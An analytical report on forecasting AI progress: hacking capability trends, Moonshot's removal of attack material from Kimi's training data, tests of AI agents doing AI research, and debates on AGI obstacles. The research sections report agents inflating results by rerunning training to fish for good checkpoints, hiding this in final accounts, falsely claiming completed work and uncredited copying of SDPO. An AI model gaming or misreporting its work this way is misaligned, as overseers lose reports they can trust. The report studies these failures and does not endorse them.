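Developers and testers still can't forecast hacking ability well. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate would multiply task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend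 predicted. AISI had found that no single omission from its data moved the February estimate outside a range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, so even a very stable trend can fail to predict the next model.

| Signal | Evidence for cyberattack | Reading | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped sub-problems | Agents have completed whole attacks on a practice network with strong security | Strong | Repeated failures against live defenders, for a reason nobody had listed |
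| Known production function | New models have beaten AISI's forecasts | Weak | Accurate forecasts, registered in advance, for several models in a row |
| Capital more than talent | Attackers can buy cheap tools and model access instead of hiring experts | Fairly strong | Hacking ability stalls while spending on models keeps rising |
| Parallel approaches | Several companies have capable models, but they build them in similar ways | Moderate | One defense stops all of these models |
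| Fast feedback | An attempt takes hours, and it is usually clear whether it worked | Strong | The targets that matter take months to test |
| Informed actors | OpenAI rated a model Critical, Anthropic held one back, and the NCSC issued an urgent warning | Strong | Tests on real networks lead them to withdraw their warnings |

The weak reading doesn't overturn the others, because a production function helps developers who have yet to reach a capability, and developers have already reached this one on practice networks. The forecasts were also wrong in the more dangerous direction. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organizations that AI progress has changed the risks they face.

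### Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking skill

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported that month in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%.

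Lowering a capability is often much easier than raising it, so a company that can deliberately do the first may not understand the capability well enough to do the second. Anyone can slow a car down by disconnecting a spark plug, without knowing how to build a faster engine. A single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of a production function. A correct forecast would be a better sign of engineering. If Moonshot had predicted a score of about 81% before training, and had made similar predictions for other amounts of removed material, it would have part of that function.

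The rise from 33% to 90.5% is more informative. Moonshot gained 57.5 percentage points in one generation and lost 9.5 of them, about a sixth, by removing the attack material. Most of the gain presumably came from better general programming and reasoning, which Moonshot wants for other reasons. Developers therefore seem able to raise hacking ability with methods they already use, whether or not they intend to.

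Moonshot has not solved the harder problem of reducing the model's cyberattack ability without making it worse at ordinary programming. If the test scores carried over to real targets, an attacker would need only about 12% more attempts for each success (0.905/0.81 ≈ 1.12). People can also download the model and train it on the missing material.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, even after the removal, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model, on three new practice networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best downloadable model in October was six to seven months behind the closed ones on Epoch AI's measure of cyber skill.

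GPT-6 Astra was already in Epoch AI's rankings that month. If the gap stays between four and seven months, then in the first half of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy. A hospital group that needs a year to replace its old software would finish too late even if it started now, so it also needs quicker measures, such as offline backups.

### Tests of whether AI can do research

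Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently published that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours but no internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and beat a strong existing method.

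Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Claude Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final account, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out.

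The comparison with SDPO sets a high bar for the models, because researchers mostly publish methods that work, and many human teams with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good. An AI company could also run many agents at once. Suppose each independent attempt had a 2% chance of matching SDPO and cost $8,000. Then 200 attempts would cost $1.6 million and have a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Someone would still have to find the real discovery among 200 write-ups that make their results look good, but rerunning the best candidates would expose most of those that had scored well by luck.

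Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, yet neither matched its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up on it after several bad results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more open-ended test, with no single score to improve, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days per question, $3,000 for model usage, extra money for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

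The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored highest on originality, with 3 and 2 out of 4, and the agent had proposed directions similar to those the authors had taken. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive results as findings. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

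The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, so a poor choice of model or tool probably doesn't explain the failures.

Newer models do somewhat better. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on 15 open scientific problems. The agents produced 135 submissions. In 90 of them, the paper didn't match its own code, and 68 contained false claims that some of the work had been completed. On a more lenient measure, GPT-6 Astra came close on 4 of the 15 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 3 each, Claude Fable 5 on 2, and the other five agents on none.

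### What happens inside the companies

Developers describe much more progress than these tests suggest. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* in May that AI had already automated a major component of AI research, mainly the coding. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI left this out of its 81-page technical description of the models.

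The strongest evidence is METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for that to be true. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three units, triple their usual amount. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

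Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of computing power. With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the current speedup of research labor is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

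The agreement between the two figures depends heavily on the assumption that discovery scales with labor to the power of one-half. If the power were two-thirds, tripling the rate would take only 5.2 times the labor, and if it were one-third, it would take 27 times. People are also poor judges of their own speedup. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

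Faster coding alone could hardly produce a tenfold speedup. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher gets twice as much done. Readers raised this limit when discussing an analysis of Anthropic's code output by Kwa, a researcher at METR. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to remove 90% of the original work, including much of the planning and interpretation. Either the staff are overestimating the speedup, or Anthropic's unreleased models help with far more than code.

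Outsiders can't easily tell which. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, according to Mowshowitz. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Google DeepMind's experience seems different. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, found that the published description of Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's automated-research thresholds as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027 at about 30%.

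### Which parts of AI research still need new ideas

The results of the outside tests and METR's estimate can both be right. In the tests, agents had to run a whole project alone, whereas at Anthropic people choose the questions and judge the results. Anthropic's staff also use newer models that the company has not released. Research can therefore speed up a great deal even though agents still can't replace researchers.

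Writing code, running experiments and improving a score on a fixed measure are already defined engineering problems. A computer can check the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several studies in which AI agents beat skilled people at such tasks, including making small language models train faster.

Some of the agents' other faults also look like ordinary engineering problems. A developer can detect when an agent ignores a page limit, leaves money unspent or inflates results, and can penalize it in training. But such penalties can also teach a model to hide the fault better, so inflated results may be the hardest of the three to fix.

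Research judgment is more likely to need a new idea. An agent has to recognize which questions are worth asking, when an approach has failed and what evidence would be convincing. It may take months to learn whether it judged correctly, so a developer has little to reward during training. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the two-paper study, told MIT Technology Review in November that it was no surprise to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Training on human judgments or building larger models might still be enough, and nobody has shown otherwise.

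Epoch AI has made a first map of the whole of AI research, dividing it into six categories and more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It drew the list from published research and brainstorming, and has asked readers to point out tasks it missed. Comparing the list with an independent one would test how complete it is.

| Signal | Evidence for fully automated AI research | Reading | What would change it |
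|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped sub-problems | More than sixty tasks, but no proven method for research judgment | Partial | Two independent lists largely agree, and each task has a working method |
| Known production function | METR's estimate of the speedup runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and it surprised forecasters | Weak | Companies correctly forecast their own speedup several times |
| Capital more than talent | Companies can buy computing power to run agents that do some of the researchers' work | Rising | Adding more agents stops producing more discoveries |
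| Parallel approaches | Several companies are working on it, with much the same kind of model | Moderate | A different method makes measurable progress on judgment |
| Fast feedback | Quick for code and test scores, slow for choosing research directions | Mixed | Early measurements reliably predict which projects will succeed |
| Informed actors | OpenAI has set a date, Anthropic expects future models to meet its threshold, and Google reports that it has not reached its own | Fairly strong, but divided | Outside assessors can publish the evidence that Anthropic redacted |

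These readings are about how close AI is to replacing researchers completely. Anthropic's threshold also counts a doubling of overall progress, which doesn't require agents to have good research judgment as long as people supply it. In June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgment was less reassuring about speed than about replacement. METR had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic a few months later, and the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz notes.

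### What investment can reveal

In 2020, Levin and Maas inferred from the laboratories' limited budgets that nobody yet had a runway to AGI. They reasoned that the big technology companies would have been spending far more if any laboratory could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach, but even Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came to only $1 billion over several years. They had also heard no credible rumors of a secret government project.

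Levin and Maas used $80 billion a year as the scale of a new Manhattan Project, and two companies have since forecast capital spending of more than twice that for 2026. In February of that year, Alphabet told investors to expect $175 billion to $185 billion, and Amazon expected about $200 billion. Much of this is for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and serving AI customers rather than research.

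Computing capacity has grown with the spending. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) reports that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better. If agents can do part of a researcher's job, buying more of this capacity is like hiring more researchers. Because chip growth has slowed worldwide, chips alone are less likely to explain Anthropic's acceleration, though Anthropic may have obtained a larger share of them.

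Today's heavy spending on AI doesn't show that companies know how to build AGI. A sudden investment of billions would have suggested this in 2020, when AI products earned very little. But according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the combined revenue of leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate at the time of writing in 2026. A company with sales growing that fast would buy chips even if its leaders didn't know how to build AGI.

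Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2020 there was a 60% chance of huge investment if a runway existed and a 5% chance if it didn't. Someone who began with a 20% estimate that a runway existed and saw no such investment should have lowered it to about 10%. Now suppose the chances are 95% and 80%, because AI sells well either way. Seeing the investment should raise a 20% estimate only to 23%.

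Investment is therefore mostly evidence of what investors believe, and much of that belief is about products that already exist. Investment can also come years after the relevant knowledge is available, so planners who wait for it may miss most of the warning. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws in January 2020, but the largest investments came years later. Similarly, Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum on the atomic bomb more than two years before the US committed to full-scale construction.

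Large investments can also be premature. Levin and Maas imagine ten crash projects, nine started too early and one successful, and argue that the possibility would still deserve serious attention. More specific spending would be better evidence of inside knowledge. For example, if a company bought chips useful only for one new training method before that method had earned any money, its leaders would probably have seen results that outsiders had not.

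### The dispute over the remaining obstacles

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that most of the remaining work toward general AI is ordinary engineering. It uses a definition of AGI with ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Khoja and Hiscott sort the advances still needed into business-as-usual engineering, standard breakthroughs and paradigm shifts. A standard breakthrough is about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, and a paradigm shift is as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They expect business-as-usual engineering to fix weaknesses in vision, hearing, speed and factual accuracy, because scores on these were already rising or some company had already done better. For example, models' scores on one set of spatial puzzles rose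 from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, while people score 88.9%.

The exception is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. A model can keep notes or hold a long conversation in its working memory, but Khoja and Hiscott think this is impractical over weeks or months. They believe one standard breakthrough may be enough to solve it. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

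Their own account implies that AGI was not yet a defined engineering problem, because it depended on a breakthrough, which nobody can schedule. The average score of 57% obscured a score of zero on one ability. The account also implies that Levin and Maas were right in 2020 that the field had no runway, because reasoning models had not yet been invented, although the lack of investment was poor evidence for that conclusion.

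Other researchers expect the remaining work to be harder. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, has argued that AI may need more fundamental advances to understand how the physical world behaves. In 2025, the best models scored only slightly above chance on a test of judging whether events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott nevertheless expected ordinary engineering to bring large improvements. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, but he said this before Anthropic's acceleration became public, so it may not reflect his current view.

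More recent evidence supports both sides. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced a test of whether models improve by repeatedly playing a complex board game. The models struggled to learn from experience, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so continual learning still looked like an obstacle. By November, Cotra was arguing that a simple extrapolation of the speedup at Anthropic leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mowshowitz also sees no clear bottleneck but allows that one could still appear.

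The extrapolation assumes that faster research will also produce the missing discoveries faster. That is plausible if finding them mainly takes many quick experiments, which agents are good at, but less so if the hard part is recognizing which unfamiliar idea deserves a year of work. The failures in the two-paper study are the best public evidence that recognizing such ideas is the hard part, but the models it tested are now at least one generation behind.

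Both dangerous capabilities could arrive before this dispute is settled. The models that solved Zero Energy didn't need to keep learning for months, because the attack took about five hours. Progress at Anthropic sped up while people still made the important choices. Continual learning and research judgment matter most for fully replacing those people, and new tests would be most useful there too. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its experiment, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models on more unpublished papers. If agents matched human results they had never seen and reported their own failures honestly, the case that AI research still needs a human discovery would be much weaker.
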